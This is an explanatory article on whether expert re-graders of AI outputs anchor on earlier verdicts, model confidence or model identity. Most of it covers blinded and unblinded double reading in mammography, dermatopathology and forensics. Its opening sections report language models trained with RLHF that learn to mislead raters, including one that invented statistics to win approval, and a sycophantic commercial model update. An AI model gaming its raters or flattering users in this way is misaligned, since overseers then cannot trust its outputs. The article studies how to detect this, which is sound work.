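# Anchoring of expert re-graders on earlier verdicts, model confidence and model identity

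## What is expert re-grading, and what might sway the re-grader?

In expert re-grading, specialists judge AI outputs that someone has already judged. Researchers use it when they doubt the first verdicts, especially when they suspect that a system has become good at winning approval without getting better at its task. The expert needs to judge from the task and the output alone. An expert who also sees the first rater's verdict, how confident the system was, or which company built it may be swayed by that information, which weakens the check.

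Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, recruited 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes per item. Each item contained a passage several thousand words long, a question with two possible answers, and a language model's answer with an argument for it. One question was whether redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read, would improve the publications or leave publishers with more funds. The model wrongly picked the second answer and backed it with quotations full of economic figures, which it had made up. The rater agreed with the model, commenting that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

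Wen and colleagues knew this because the question came with an answer key, which three to five readers had settled without a time limit. Most of what people ask of an AI system has no answer key. To check whether the rater was right, a developer must give the item to an expert, perhaps weeks later, with enough time to read the whole passage. The expert who judges the item again is the re-grader, and the earlier verdict, whether from a human rater or an automatic grader, is the first-round label. If the re-grader's screen shows the word "correct" beside the model's answer, that label may influence the second verdict.

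### How models learn from approval

A rater's mistake matters beyond the single item because developers train models on human approval. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people pick the better of two outputs for the same prompt. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that such comparisons avoid the inconsistency of people's numerical ratings. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output people would prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

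This process involves three quantities that are easy to confuse: the correctness of an output, the verdict of a rater with limited time, and the reward model's imitation of that verdict. Training raises the score the reward model gives. If raters favor confident statistics, the reward model learns this preference, and the language model can score higher by supplying statistics, true or false. Feedback exploitation, as the term is used here, means that a model gains approval through its raters' errors rather than through better work.

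In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, RLHF raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points on reading questions, in the version whose reward model learned from general chatbot preferences, and by 14.3 points on programming problems, while correctness barely changed. However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the training code and found that it cut the passages so short that roughly 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward model never saw the passage. A model trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so it learns to sound convincing instead. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the exploitation of the reward model disappeared. They did not rerun the human study.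 They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute how strongly ordinary training realises it.

Other evidence for the incentive does not depend on that code. After RLHF, a model in *Machine Bullshit* (2025) earned the evaluator's top mark more than 80% of the time, but empty rhetoric, selective truths, weasel words and unverified claims became more common on one of the paper's benchmarks. Something similar happened in a commercial product in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the training signals, which probably helped make the model sycophantic, that is, eager to please at the expense of good advice. Users who tried the update before launch liked it, but some of the company's expert testers felt that the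 model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later.

### Why the second verdict serves as the yardstick

Experts are entitled to overrule raters mostly because they have more time, though skill matters too. In a pilot for the programming task, Wen and colleagues found that people checking a program wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for it. The benchmark has an average of 34 tests per problem, designed by people working without a time limit. Commercial raters work under similar time pressure. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a September 2025 Guardian report that described a rater of Google's AI products who had ten minutes for each task. Google replied, in a statement quoted in Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, that such ratings help it measure its systems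 but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". In a survey of American data workers by the union CWA, more than half of those who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work.

Expert re-graders are fallible even when they have plenty of time. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate the same 360 AI responses to mental-health messages using a shared scoring guide. Their agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, and was worst on suicide and self-harm. The researchers used interviews to trace the disagreements to different clinical philosophies, such as putting safety first or keeping the patient engaged. So a re-grader who rejects what a rater approved may have caught an error or may hold a different standard.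 Cues such as an earlier verdict or the model's identity also seem likely to influence re-graders more when experts' own judgements are this unsettled.

The statistic researchers most want from a re-grade is the false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters approve. Suppose raters label 200 outputs, and experts then judge 120 of them right and 80 wrong. If the raters approved 112 of the right outputs and 32 of the wrong ones, the false positive rate is 32 out of 80, or 40%. Dividing 32 by all 144 approvals would instead give the share of approvals that are mistaken. Both the 32 and the 80 depend on the experts' judgments. Each time an expert accepts a rater's mistaken approval, both counts fall by one, which lowers the rate and makes the raters look more reliable than they were.

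### What a re-grader may see

A cue is any information shown to a re-grader other than the task and the output. The most direct cue is the first-round label. An expert who reads "approved" or "rejected" before opening the item starts with a conclusion and may look for reasons to support it. In a study of feedback exploitation, the "approved" label is more harmful because the researchers are trying to count wrongly approved outputs, and a re-grader swayed by the label could miss some of them.

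Model confidence is harder to isolate, because some of it is expressed in the answer itself. Removing a phrase like "this is certainly the case" changes the answer being judged, whereas a researcher can leave out a figure printed beside it, such as 95%. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a hedged, accurate one. If experts share this preference, a high figure should make them more likely to approve an answer, and a low one should make them look harder for faults. A re-grading sheet can also show the expert how confident the earlier rater was, if it copies verdicts recorded on a scale like the one Wen and colleagues used, which had five steps from 0% to 100%.

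How a system's name sways the re-grader depends on the system's reputation. An expert may give an output the benefit of the doubt if it comes from a respected system, but not if they associate the system with blunders. Knowing the model's version can also matter. Wen and colleagues did not tell their raters whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. A rater who knew, and who expected training to help, would have had a reason to grade the later model more leniently.

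Knowing the study's hypothesis tends to push re-graders away from the first-round label. Experts who have heard that a project is looking for raters' mistakes know what result would count as a success, and they may reject approvals that were sound. Seeing the first-round label pulls them toward it, so when they know both the label and the hypothesis, the two biases can partly cancel. The overturn rate, the share of first-round labels the re-grader disagrees with, could then look reasonable even though neither bias is small.

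### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) gave the classic account of this pull in *Judgment under Uncertainty*. They called it anchoring: "different starting points yield different estimates, which are biased toward the initial values". In one experiment, they asked people to estimate quantities such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Participants first watched a wheel of fortune produce a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the true value was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The number had no bearing on the question, yet the median estimate was 25 among those who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

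People can also anchor on a starting point they produce themselves. In a second experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate the product of the numbers from 1 to 8. The median estimate was 512 among students who saw the series in ascending order and 2,250 among those who saw it in descending order, with the large numbers first. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had apparently multiplied the first few terms and adjusted the result upward, but by far too little.

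Expert re-grading differs from the anchoring tasks that Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974. Students in one task had five seconds to answer, and the tasks called for a number, whereas a re-grader usually gives a yes or a no. Tversky and Kahneman noted that experienced researchers fall into the same biases "when they think intuitively", but a careful re-grader may not be thinking intuitively. Participants could also see that the wheel's number was random, so any movement towards it was a mistake, whereas a rater's verdict usually carries some information.

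Convergence is any shift towards a cue, and anchoring is the part of that shift that goes beyond what the cue justifies as evidence. Suppose an expert has read an output and thinks it equally likely to be right or wrong, and that raters approve 70% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones. On learning that a rater approved this output, the expert should move from 50% to 70% confidence that it is right. An expert who moves to 90% has converged by 40 points, of which 20 are anchoring. If raters also approve 70% of wrong outputs, their approval is not evidence and the expert should not move. Successful feedback exploitation pushes raters towards that condition, so whether following their label is an error depends partly on whether they were misled, which the re-grade is meant to find out.

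Conformity, automation bias and alliterative error all overlap with anchoring. Conformity is going along with other people, out of deference or a wish not to stand out, so it depends on whose verdict it is and who will see the reply. Anchoring can occur without these social pressures, as when the anchor is a number from a wheel of fortune. Automation bias is over-reliance on a machine's advice. It is relevant here because first-round labels increasingly come from machines. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), for example, describes training in which an AI evaluator, working from written principles, replaces or supplements the human raters. Alliterative error is radiologists' term for one reader repeating an earlier reader's mistake, an outcome that either anchoring or conformity could produce.

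*An Avoidable Cognitive Error in Chest Radiography* describes a round structure that was plainly visible on three successive chest images but that radiologists misjudged each time. The first misjudgement could have been a simple slip. The article attributes the second and third to the influence of the earlier reports, which is plausible, but one case cannot establish it because three readers working independently might have dismissed the same structure. Distinguishing influence from coincidence requires comparing readers who saw the earlier verdict with readers who did not.

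### Blinded, unblinded and staged designs

A re-grade is blinded if the expert cannot see the cue and unblinded if they can. The cue has to be named, because an expert who cannot see the first-round label may still see the system's name. Comparing blinded and unblinded re-grades of similar outputs gives the size of the convergence. The best-studied case is mammography, where a second reader checks the first under both arrangements. In the count above, blinded experts disagreed with 40 of the 200 labels (8 rejections and 32 approvals), an overturn rate of 20%. Suppose experts who could see the labels would have disagreed with only 30, which is 10 fewer. The adoption rate, written *a*, is this drop as a share of the blinded disagreements, here 10 out of 40, or 0.25. It measures convergence but not how much of the convergence was warranted.

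A staged reveal combines both designs in one sitting. The expert records a verdict blind, then sees the cue and may revise, and the researchers keep both verdicts. Radiologists have long had similar advice. *Role of AI in diagnostic imaging error reduction*, a veterinary review, repeats the suggestion that they read previous reports only after interpreting the images themselves, and *Errors in Radiology* recommends looking at the images before the patient's history. The procedure shows how each expert's verdict on each case changes after seeing the cue. However, an expert who has just committed to a verdict may cling to it, much as people in the multiplication experiment stayed too close to a starting point they had produced themselves. The revisions could therefore understate the effect the same cue would have had if the expert had seen it first.

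## Do second readers of mammograms follow the first reader?

European guidelines recommend that two specialists examine every screening mammogram (breast X-ray). Some screening centres hide the first specialist's verdict from the second and others show it, so researchers can use their records to compare blinded and unblinded second judgements across more than a million women.

Each reader decides whether to give the woman a normal result or recall her for further tests. Reading a mammogram takes 33 to 48 seconds on average, according to the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019). The first reader's decision corresponds to the first-round label and the second reader to the re-grader, although the second reader's job is to give a fresh opinion rather than to check the first reader's decision.

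When the two readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman. Others use arbitration, in which a third reader or a small panel looks at the mammogram and decides.

Researchers can also check how accurate screening readers were, because most cancers that readers miss surface later. A cancer that surfaces between two screening rounds is called an interval cancer. A programme's sensitivity is the share of cancers it caught, counting interval cancers as misses. Its positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer, which was a little over one in five in both the Dutch and the English data.

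### Alternating months in the Netherlands

Between 2009 and 2011, a screening programme in the south of the Netherlands switched between blinded and unblinded second reading every month. *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded* (Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues, 2015) covers 44,491 screens from the blinded months and 42,996 from the unblinded months. The programme had no arbitration, so if the two radiologists disagreed, the woman went to hospital for tests.

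Hiding the first verdict raised the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.3% and sensitivity from 76% to 83%. Radiologists found 7.4 cancers per 1,000 screens in months when the first verdict was hidden and 6.5 in months when it was visible. Interval cancers fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 when the verdict was hidden, according to the summary by Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*. The difference in cancers found, taken alone, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), but the difference in sensitivity probably is not (p = 0.01). Both differences are based on fewer than 800 cancers.

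The extra recalls led to more false alarms, which rose from 2.2% to 2.6% of all screens, and to more biopsies of healthy women. Weber and colleagues found that among women whose tests came back benign, ultrasound-guided biopsies rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per 1,000 screens and X-ray-guided biopsies from 4.7 to 5.9. Together, that is about 2.4 more benign biopsies per 1,000 women screened, compared with 0.9 more cancers found. The positive predictive value hardly changed (22% blinded, 23% unblinded), so the additional recalls were about as likely to reveal cancer as the others.

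We can't tell from these totals what the second readers did, but the Dutch researchers also counted disagreements in an overlapping set of 84,927 screens. For 57.2% of the women recalled in the blinded months, only one of the two radiologists had wanted a recall. In the unblinded months, the figure was 29.1%. Multiplying these shares by the recall rates in this set (3.4% and 2.8%) gives 19 disagreements per 1,000 screens with the first verdict hidden and 8 with it visible, so showing the verdict cut disagreements by more than half.

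Dutch second readers could add a recall but not cancel one. So unless first readers behaved differently from month to month, the 6 recalls per 1,000 that disappeared in the unblinded months were of women whom the first reader had passed and a blinded second reader would have flagged. Over the same months, recalls on which both readers agreed rose from about 15 to 20 per 1,000. In those 5 extra cases, a blinded second reader would have objected to the recall. By this reckoning, second readers moved towards both "normal" and "recall", by similar amounts.

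The two movements may have different causes, though. Once the first reader had recalled a woman, the second reader could not change what happened to her. A radiologist with hundreds of images to get through may have clicked "agree" rather than record a pointless objection. Agreement with a "normal" verdict is harder to explain this way, because the second reader's opinion then decided whether the woman went to hospital.

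### More than a million women in England

The English evidence is much larger but less tidy. Cooper and colleagues analysed records for 1,119,191 women at 43 English screening centres. The records came from a trial about the order in which readers view cases, which ran from December 2012 to November 2014. Every centre sent disagreements to arbitration. The national software lets a centre hide the first reader's opinion by showing the word "Entered" in its place, and second readers could not see that opinion for 34.2% of the women.

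When the first reader had recalled a woman, second readers disagreed in 38.61% of cases if they could not see the verdict and in 33.01% if they could. Disagreement was therefore about one-seventh lower when the verdict was visible, an adoption rate of roughly 0.15. Cooper and colleagues then used a statistical model to adjust for the woman's age, whether it was her first screen, and differences between readers and between centres. For a first screen, the second reader had a 69.8% chance of agreeing with a recall when blinded to the verdict and a 74.7% chance when unblinded.

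A "normal" verdict had no such effect. When the first reader gave one, the modelled chance that the second reader would recall the woman was 2.33% blinded and 2.32% unblinded. The raw rates, calculated from the published counts for first and later screens combined, were 1.70% and 1.69%.

The main weakness of these figures is that nobody assigned centres to hide or show the first reader's verdict. Of the 43 centres, 14 nearly always hid it, 23 nearly always showed it and 6 did both, so the comparison is mostly between different centres. First readers recalled 5.09% of women where the second reader was blinded and 5.35% where the second reader was not. Copying cannot explain this difference, because first readers had no earlier verdict to see. The centres that showed verdicts may have served different women or had less experienced staff, or first readers may recall more women when they know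 that a colleague will see their decision.

This difference does not easily explain the pull towards "recall". If staff at the unblinded centres were just readier to recall women, their second readers should also have flagged more of the women whom the first reader had passed, but they did not. Teams with closer shared standards would agree more often about recalls, but their second readers would also make fewer recalls alone, and this did not happen either. These differences could produce the pattern only if both were present in the right proportions. Influence is the simpler explanation, but the study did not measure reading behaviour, so it cannot settle the question.

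Blinding was also imperfect, because a second reader could find the first verdict in the woman's paper notes. Cooper and colleagues think this was rare, since readers in a busy screening service have no time to look through the notes. Any who did would have made the blinded group more like the unblinded one, so the real bias towards "recall" would be somewhat larger than measured.

When a second reader drops an objection to a recall and goes along with the first reader, the objection was usually sound. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS*, analysed only the 401,682 women from the same trial whose two readers had worked independently. Their tables show that blinded second readers rejected 7,896 of the first readers' 20,563 recalls. In 97% of those rejections, the records showed no cancer at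 that screen, before the next one or at the next one. The share without cancer was 83% among all first-reader recalls, so the second readers objected mostly to the weaker ones.

### Why hiding the verdict had opposite effects on recalls

In the Netherlands, hiding the first verdict increased recalls. In England it went with fewer of them, 3.96% after arbitration against 4.16%.

| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded | England, blinded | England, unblinded |
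|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | all recalled | all recalled | arbitration | arbitration |
| Women recalled | 3.3% | 2.8% | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 22% | 23% | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 82.4% | 82.6% |

The Netherlands followed interval cancers for two years and England for three, so the sensitivities are comparable only within a country.

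The signs are opposite because of how disagreements are resolved. Under the Dutch rule, a second reader who copies a "recall" verdict changes nothing, because the woman would have gone to hospital anyway, but copying a "normal" verdict removes a recall the second reader would otherwise have made. Copying can therefore only lower the number of recalls, and hiding the first reader's verdict raises it.

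Under the English rule, cases on which the two readers disagree go to arbitration, which usually ends without a recall. The published counts imply that arbitrators recalled about 23% of the women over whom blinded readers disagreed. This estimate assumes that every woman both readers wanted to recall was recalled, although some centres sent a portion of those cases to arbitration too. When a second reader copies a "recall" verdict instead of disagreeing, the woman is recalled without arbitration. Hiding the first reader's verdict prevents this copying and so reduces recalls.

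The Dutch mammograms provide a test of this account, because the researchers later had a third radiologist arbitrate the disputed ones. Arbitration would have lowered the recall rate from 3.4% to 2.2% in the blinded months and from 2.8% to 2.3% in the unblinded months. With only the rule changed, blinded reading would have produced slightly fewer recalls than unblinded reading instead of more. The positive predictive value would have been 31.2% blinded and 27.5% unblinded, a gap in the same direction as the English one. Cooper and colleagues note that nobody tested these differences between blinded and unblinded reading statistically, and that the third reader was judging old images outside clinical practice. Arbitration would also have removed most of the sensitivity gained by blinding. Sensitivity in the blinded months would have dropped from 83.2% to 76.0%, because the third reader dismissed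 some cancers that only one of the first two readers had spotted.

The rule explains the direction of the English difference, but its size is harder to attribute. The gap is 2 recalls per 1,000 women. If unblinded second readers had objected as often as blinded ones, they would have disputed about 2,200 more recalls, and arbitrators who sent home 77% of those women would have cut the recall rate by 2.3 per 1,000, which is close to the whole gap. But first readers also recalled 2.6 more women per 1,000 when reading was unblinded. By the same calculation, that would leave just under 2 extra recalls per 1,000 after arbitration, which is also close to the whole gap. Together the two effects would produce about twice the gap that Cooper and colleagues observed, so how much copying contributed cannot be determined from the final recall rate.

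The six centres that used both arrangements offer a better comparison, because their blinded and unblinded readings came from the same services. A centre counted as using both if at least 5% of its mammograms fell under each arrangement, a threshold that the researchers call arbitrary. These centres screened 179,573 women. The odds of a final recall were about 12% lower when the second reader was blinded, close to the 13% in the main analysis for a woman of average age who had been screened before. This makes differences between centres a less likely explanation for the lower recall rate, but differences within centres remain. Readers chose the setting themselves, so if the more experienced readers at a centre preferred to work blind, their skill would look like an effect of blinding.

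In England, cancer detection and sensitivity barely differed between blinded and unblinded second reading, but unblinded reading led to more unnecessary recalls, if the link is causal. In the Netherlands, it led to more missed cancers. Part of this contrast comes from what happens after readers disagree, so comparing only the final decisions could mislead a researcher about how seeing the first verdict affects second readers. For a re-grade of AI outputs, it is safer to compare the re-graders' own verdicts before anyone resolves the disagreements.

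### Why English readers did not copy "normal"

The rule for disagreements does not by itself explain why English second readers ignored a "normal" verdict. Whether or not they could see the first reader's verdict, they flagged 17 of every 1,000 women whom that reader had passed. A sample this large would have clearly shown a fall of four to six recalls per 1,000 screens, like the one in the Netherlands.

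One possible reason is that a second reader learns little from a "normal" verdict. In the blinded readings that Quinn and colleagues analysed, 1.8% of women who had attended before had a cancer found at that screen, at the next one or in between. The figure was 22.5% among those the first reader recalled and 0.9% among those the first reader passed. Learning of a recall should therefore change a second reader's mind far more than learning of a pass. A recall also comes with details, because NHS England's guidance for readers, *Breast screening*, updated in 2024, requires anyone who recommends further tests to enter a reason, which all readers of that mammogram share. A colleague who sees the reason knows what worried the first reader, whereas a pass gives no indication of where to look.

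This explains why English readers responded to one verdict and not the other, but the same reasoning applies to Dutch radiologists, who apparently responded to both. A clearer difference between the countries is what happens when the second reader disagrees. When an English reader flags a woman whom a colleague has passed, the case goes to arbitrators, who will correct most mistakes. A Dutch reader who did so sent her to hospital without a third opinion, knowing that most such referrals end in a false alarm. That might well make a radiologist hesitate to refer a woman with a borderline shadow. No study has tested this by changing the referral rule while readers were at work.

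*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) followed 99,013 later screens in the same southern Dutch region. Second readers did not see the first reader's verdict, and women were recalled whenever the two disagreed. First readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. Second readers recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer, or 12% of all the cancers the radiologists found. If second readers had deferred to the first reader's "normal", some of those 82 cancers would have been found only later. The radiologists could still see whether the mammographer, who takes the images, would have recalled the woman, so their readings were not blind to every earlier opinion.

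The difference between the countries may also be smaller than it looks. In England, first readers at unblinded centres recalled about 5% more women than those at blinded centres. If second readers at the unblinded centres were also more inclined to recall, they should have flagged slightly more of the women whom the first reader had passed. They flagged the same number as at blinded centres, so they may have been pulled weakly towards "normal", though far less than the Dutch readers. The Dutch inference assumes that first readers applied the same standard in blinded and unblinded months. First readers who knew that a colleague would see their decision might have been more reluctant to recall, which would lower the total number of recalls even if second readers didn't copy them.

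### Who copies whom

Second readers probably defer more to some colleagues than to others. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where the second reader starts without seeing the first reader's opinion or identity but may choose to look at them. Eleven readers formed 81 pairs, counting each order separately. Agreement within pairs, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96.

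Agreement was higher when the first reader was the more experienced of the two and lower when the second reader was (a correlation of −0.395 with the second reader's lead in years of experience). Two people who judge the same sort of images independently should agree equally often whoever goes first, so this pattern suggests that junior second readers were looking at the first reader's verdict and deferring to it. However, some pairs read only a little over a hundred cases together, and the records do not show when anyone looked. The design resembles a staged reveal, but the system did not keep the most useful part, which is the second reader's opinion before looking.

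de Vries and colleagues found no relation between a pair's agreement and its rates of recall or cancer detection. They warn that this does not rule one out, since the estimates for the smaller pairs were unstable and the study had no data on interval cancers. They suggest that services could let newly qualified readers see the first opinion as a form of training. That may be good for the new reader, but it gives up the independent second opinion in the meantime.

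Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, randomly varied whether the first opinion came from a radiologist or an AI system. Every second reader saw that opinion, so the experiment cannot measure the effect of hiding it. The monthly alternation in the Netherlands is still the closest thing to an experiment on blinding in routine screening.

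### What the guidelines say about blinding

Cooper and colleagues recount that European guidance used to recommend that the second reader work blind, but later dropped the advice. For the 2019 recommendation on double reading, the expert group pooled all forms of double reading, "blinded or not", and compared them with single reading. It mentioned formal blinding only as a way to improve future research. In July 2026 the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* still conditionally recommended double reading with consensus or arbitration, but did not specify whether the second reader should see the first verdict.

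NHS England requires double reading but makes blind reading optional. In its guidance, it notes that "some" consider blind reading the best method, and cites the Dutch study for the view that blinding raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, the share of healthy women who correctly get a normal result. The Dutch study is an odd precedent for a service with arbitration. In the English data, specificity was slightly higher with blinding (96.89% against 96.68%) and sensitivity was the same. Cooper and colleagues recommend blinding for centres that arbitrate disagreements, and the southern Dutch region switched from unblinded to blinded reading in 2015, according to *Predictors of re-attendance at biennial screening mammography following a false positive referral*. NHS England also warns that in centres that choose blind reading, paperwork may reveal the first reader's verdict, because current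 computer systems do not fully support reading without paper.

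## Do other experts follow a colleague's verdict that they have been shown?

Screening records cannot fully separate the influence of a first verdict from other differences between the centres that showed it and those that hid it. Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem through random assignment in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, an experiment with skin biopsies. They recruited 149 dermatopathologists, doctors who diagnose skin disease under the microscope. The researchers randomly assigned whether the doctors saw a colleague's diagnosis, and whether it was milder or more severe than their own.

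### Skin biopsies read twice

Each doctor received one of five sets of 18 slides of growths of the skin's pigment cells, which range from harmless moles to melanoma. The doctors sorted the growths into five classes of increasing severity without seeing anyone else's diagnosis. At least 12 months later, the researchers sent them the same slides again. According to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?*, they did not tell the doctors that the slides were the same. This time a random selection of the slides came with another dermatopathologist's diagnosis. For the rest, the researchers told the doctors that no earlier diagnosis was available.

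The colleagues' diagnoses were real, but the researchers chose only ones that differed from the doctor's own diagnosis a year earlier. Doctors shown a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own as when they saw none (95% confidence interval 1.34 to 1.73). Doctors shown a less severe one were 1.38 times as likely to lower their own (1.19 to 1.59).

The comparison with unlabelled slides matters because doctors often classify a difficult slide differently the second time anyway. If 20% of diagnoses would have gone up without a cue, a ratio of 1.52 means about 30% went up with one.

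Elmore and colleagues had the same doctors read slides with and without a colleague's earlier diagnosis, and chose at random which slides had one. Differences in skill or difficulty should therefore even out, which they may not when screening centres are compared. The study also randomised whether the earlier diagnosis was severe or mild. The doctors' own diagnoses went up after a severe one and down after a mild one, so they were responding to what the colleague had concluded. If seeing any earlier diagnosis had only made them look longer or more cautious, their diagnoses would have gone up in both cases.

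A panel of three specialists had already agreed on a reference diagnosis for every slide. If a doctor's first reading matched it, the conflicting diagnosis they saw a year later was necessarily wrong. Doctors moved towards these wrong diagnoses too. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* gives ratios of 1.96 for moving up from a correct reading and 1.37 for moving down from one. For doctors whose first reading was wrong, the ratios were 1.46 and 1.32. These differences don't establish that correct readings are easier to change, because the confidence intervals overlap and doctors who were right the first time may rarely change their diagnosis unprompted, so that even a small shift produces a large ratio.

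The doctors were poor judges of how much first opinions influenced them. Before the trial, 31% said "not at all" and the others said "somewhat", according to MDedge. Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022) adds that none reported a great influence. In the trial, the doctors who had reported no influence followed milder diagnoses about as much as the others did. They followed more severe ones somewhat less (a ratio of 1.29 against 1.64), but that difference could be due to chance. A researcher therefore can't find unbiased re-graders by asking experts whether labels influence them.

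The researchers think the trial may understate the effect. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) lists their reasons: some doctors may have kept notes from the first round, people may be less open to influence in a test, and all the participants were highly qualified. On the other hand, every diagnosis the doctors saw contradicted their own earlier reading, whereas in ordinary practice many first opinions would match the second doctor's view. The trial therefore measures how strongly a contrary verdict influences doctors, not whether seeing first opinions makes them less accurate overall.

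### More agreement at the same accuracy

Several of the same researchers tested overall accuracy in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022). They put together groups of three dermatopathologists for each of 100 biopsies. In the blinded groups, all three had worked independently. In the unblinded groups, the second doctor saw the first one's diagnosis and the third saw both. The group's answer was the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed.

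Unblinded groups were right 69.9% of the time and blinded groups 69.2%, compared with 65.3% for single doctors. But all three doctors agreed in 59.8% of unblinded groups and only 49.9% of blinded ones. Among groups that were wrong, 29.9% of the unblinded ones were unanimous, compared with 19.0% of the blinded ones. Anyone who took unanimity as a sign of correctness would therefore have been misled more often by the unblinded groups.

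Following a colleague doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy, because doctors follow correct diagnoses as well as mistaken ones. Here a single doctor was right about two times in three, so the gains and losses could cancel out. The outputs that matter most in a study of feedback exploitation are the wrong ones that raters approved. The visible verdict on those outputs is always mistaken, so there would be no gains to offset the losses.

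This comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised trial because the blinded opinions came from an earlier project with different, slightly less experienced doctors. Third reviewers were also more confident when they agreed with both colleagues, by about half a point on a six-point scale. Kerr and colleagues warn that unanimity could lead to misplaced confidence, but easy slides would also produce both agreement and confidence.

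Discussion can have a similar effect. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. Discussing a case increased agreement within pairs but not between them. If discussion had led reviewers to the right answer, agreement between pairs should have increased too.

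### When the colleague's verdict comes first

Forensic laboratories often have a second examiner check the first one's conclusion, which is similar to re-grading. *Cognitive biases in the peer review of bullet and cartridge case comparison* is a field study of examiners who judge whether two bullets or cartridge cases came from the same gun. Reviewers disagreed with 42.3% of the proposed conclusions when the review was blind and 12.5% when it was not. If the blind and non-blind reviews covered similar cases, the adoption rate was about 0.70, far above the 0.15 among English mammogram readers. Real casework has no answer key, so we cannot tell how many of the objections lost in non-blind review were justified.

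In an older study of school examinations, *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, Murphy (1979) had two senior examiners mark copies of the same 200 scripts. Murphy left the original examiner's marks and comments visible on 100 scripts and removed them from the other 100. Removing them made a "considerable difference" to how closely the two examiners' marks agreed with each other and with the original marks. With only two examiners, the size of the difference could reflect their personal habits. Murphy also removed marks and comments together, so their effects can't be separated. A visible mark might pull a second examiner towards it, but a comment might point out a real mistake that they would otherwise have missed.

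Fingerprint examiners reacted differently. One examiner decides whether a crime-scene mark matches a known person's print, and another verifies the decision. Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009), in *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six pairs of prints. A control group of 15 saw only the prints. Another 12 also saw a worksheet with a trained examiner's conclusions. The other 16 saw conclusions that supposedly came from an internationally known expert's real case, along with a copy of an official report.

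The specialists who saw misleading conclusions made significantly fewer errors than the control group, so they were not simply following the worksheets. They also gave fewer definite answers, having become more reluctant to declare a match. The researchers repeated the experiment with 86 medical students who had no training in fingerprints, and the students did tend to follow wrong conclusions. They made 46 errors compared with the specialists' 4, more than five times as many per person.

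One possible explanation is that a famous expert's worksheet in a research study looked like a trap. Some specialists may also have disagreed with the worksheet but answered "inconclusive" to avoid contradicting it outright. A re-grade could easily miss this form of influence. If re-graders may answer "can't tell", a visible label could lead some of them to abstain instead of objecting, which would lower the overturn rate even though nobody had endorsed a wrong answer.

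The experiment also does not show that fingerprint examiners are immune to outside information. *Does Contextual Information Affect Expert Opinions?* (2006) describes earlier work by Itiel Dror and colleagues at the University of Southampton, who concluded that irrelevant and misleading context can affect examiners' decisions. With few specialists and only six comparisons, the experiment by Langenburg and colleagues is too small to overturn that conclusion, but it does show that experts do not always move towards the verdict they see.

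### When experts have already made up their minds

Some pathologists look at the slide before they read the colleague's opinion. Nima Mesbah Ardakani, a dermatopathologist in Perth, described this practice to The Medical Republic in *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?*. Because the second doctor still sees the first report, the practice avoids a problem raised by Ruifeng Guo of the Mayo Clinic, who told MDedge that hiding the report altogether can deprive the second doctor of critical information. But it protects experts' judgement only if they keep to their own view when they should after reading the colleague's, and research on peer review gives some idea of whether they do.

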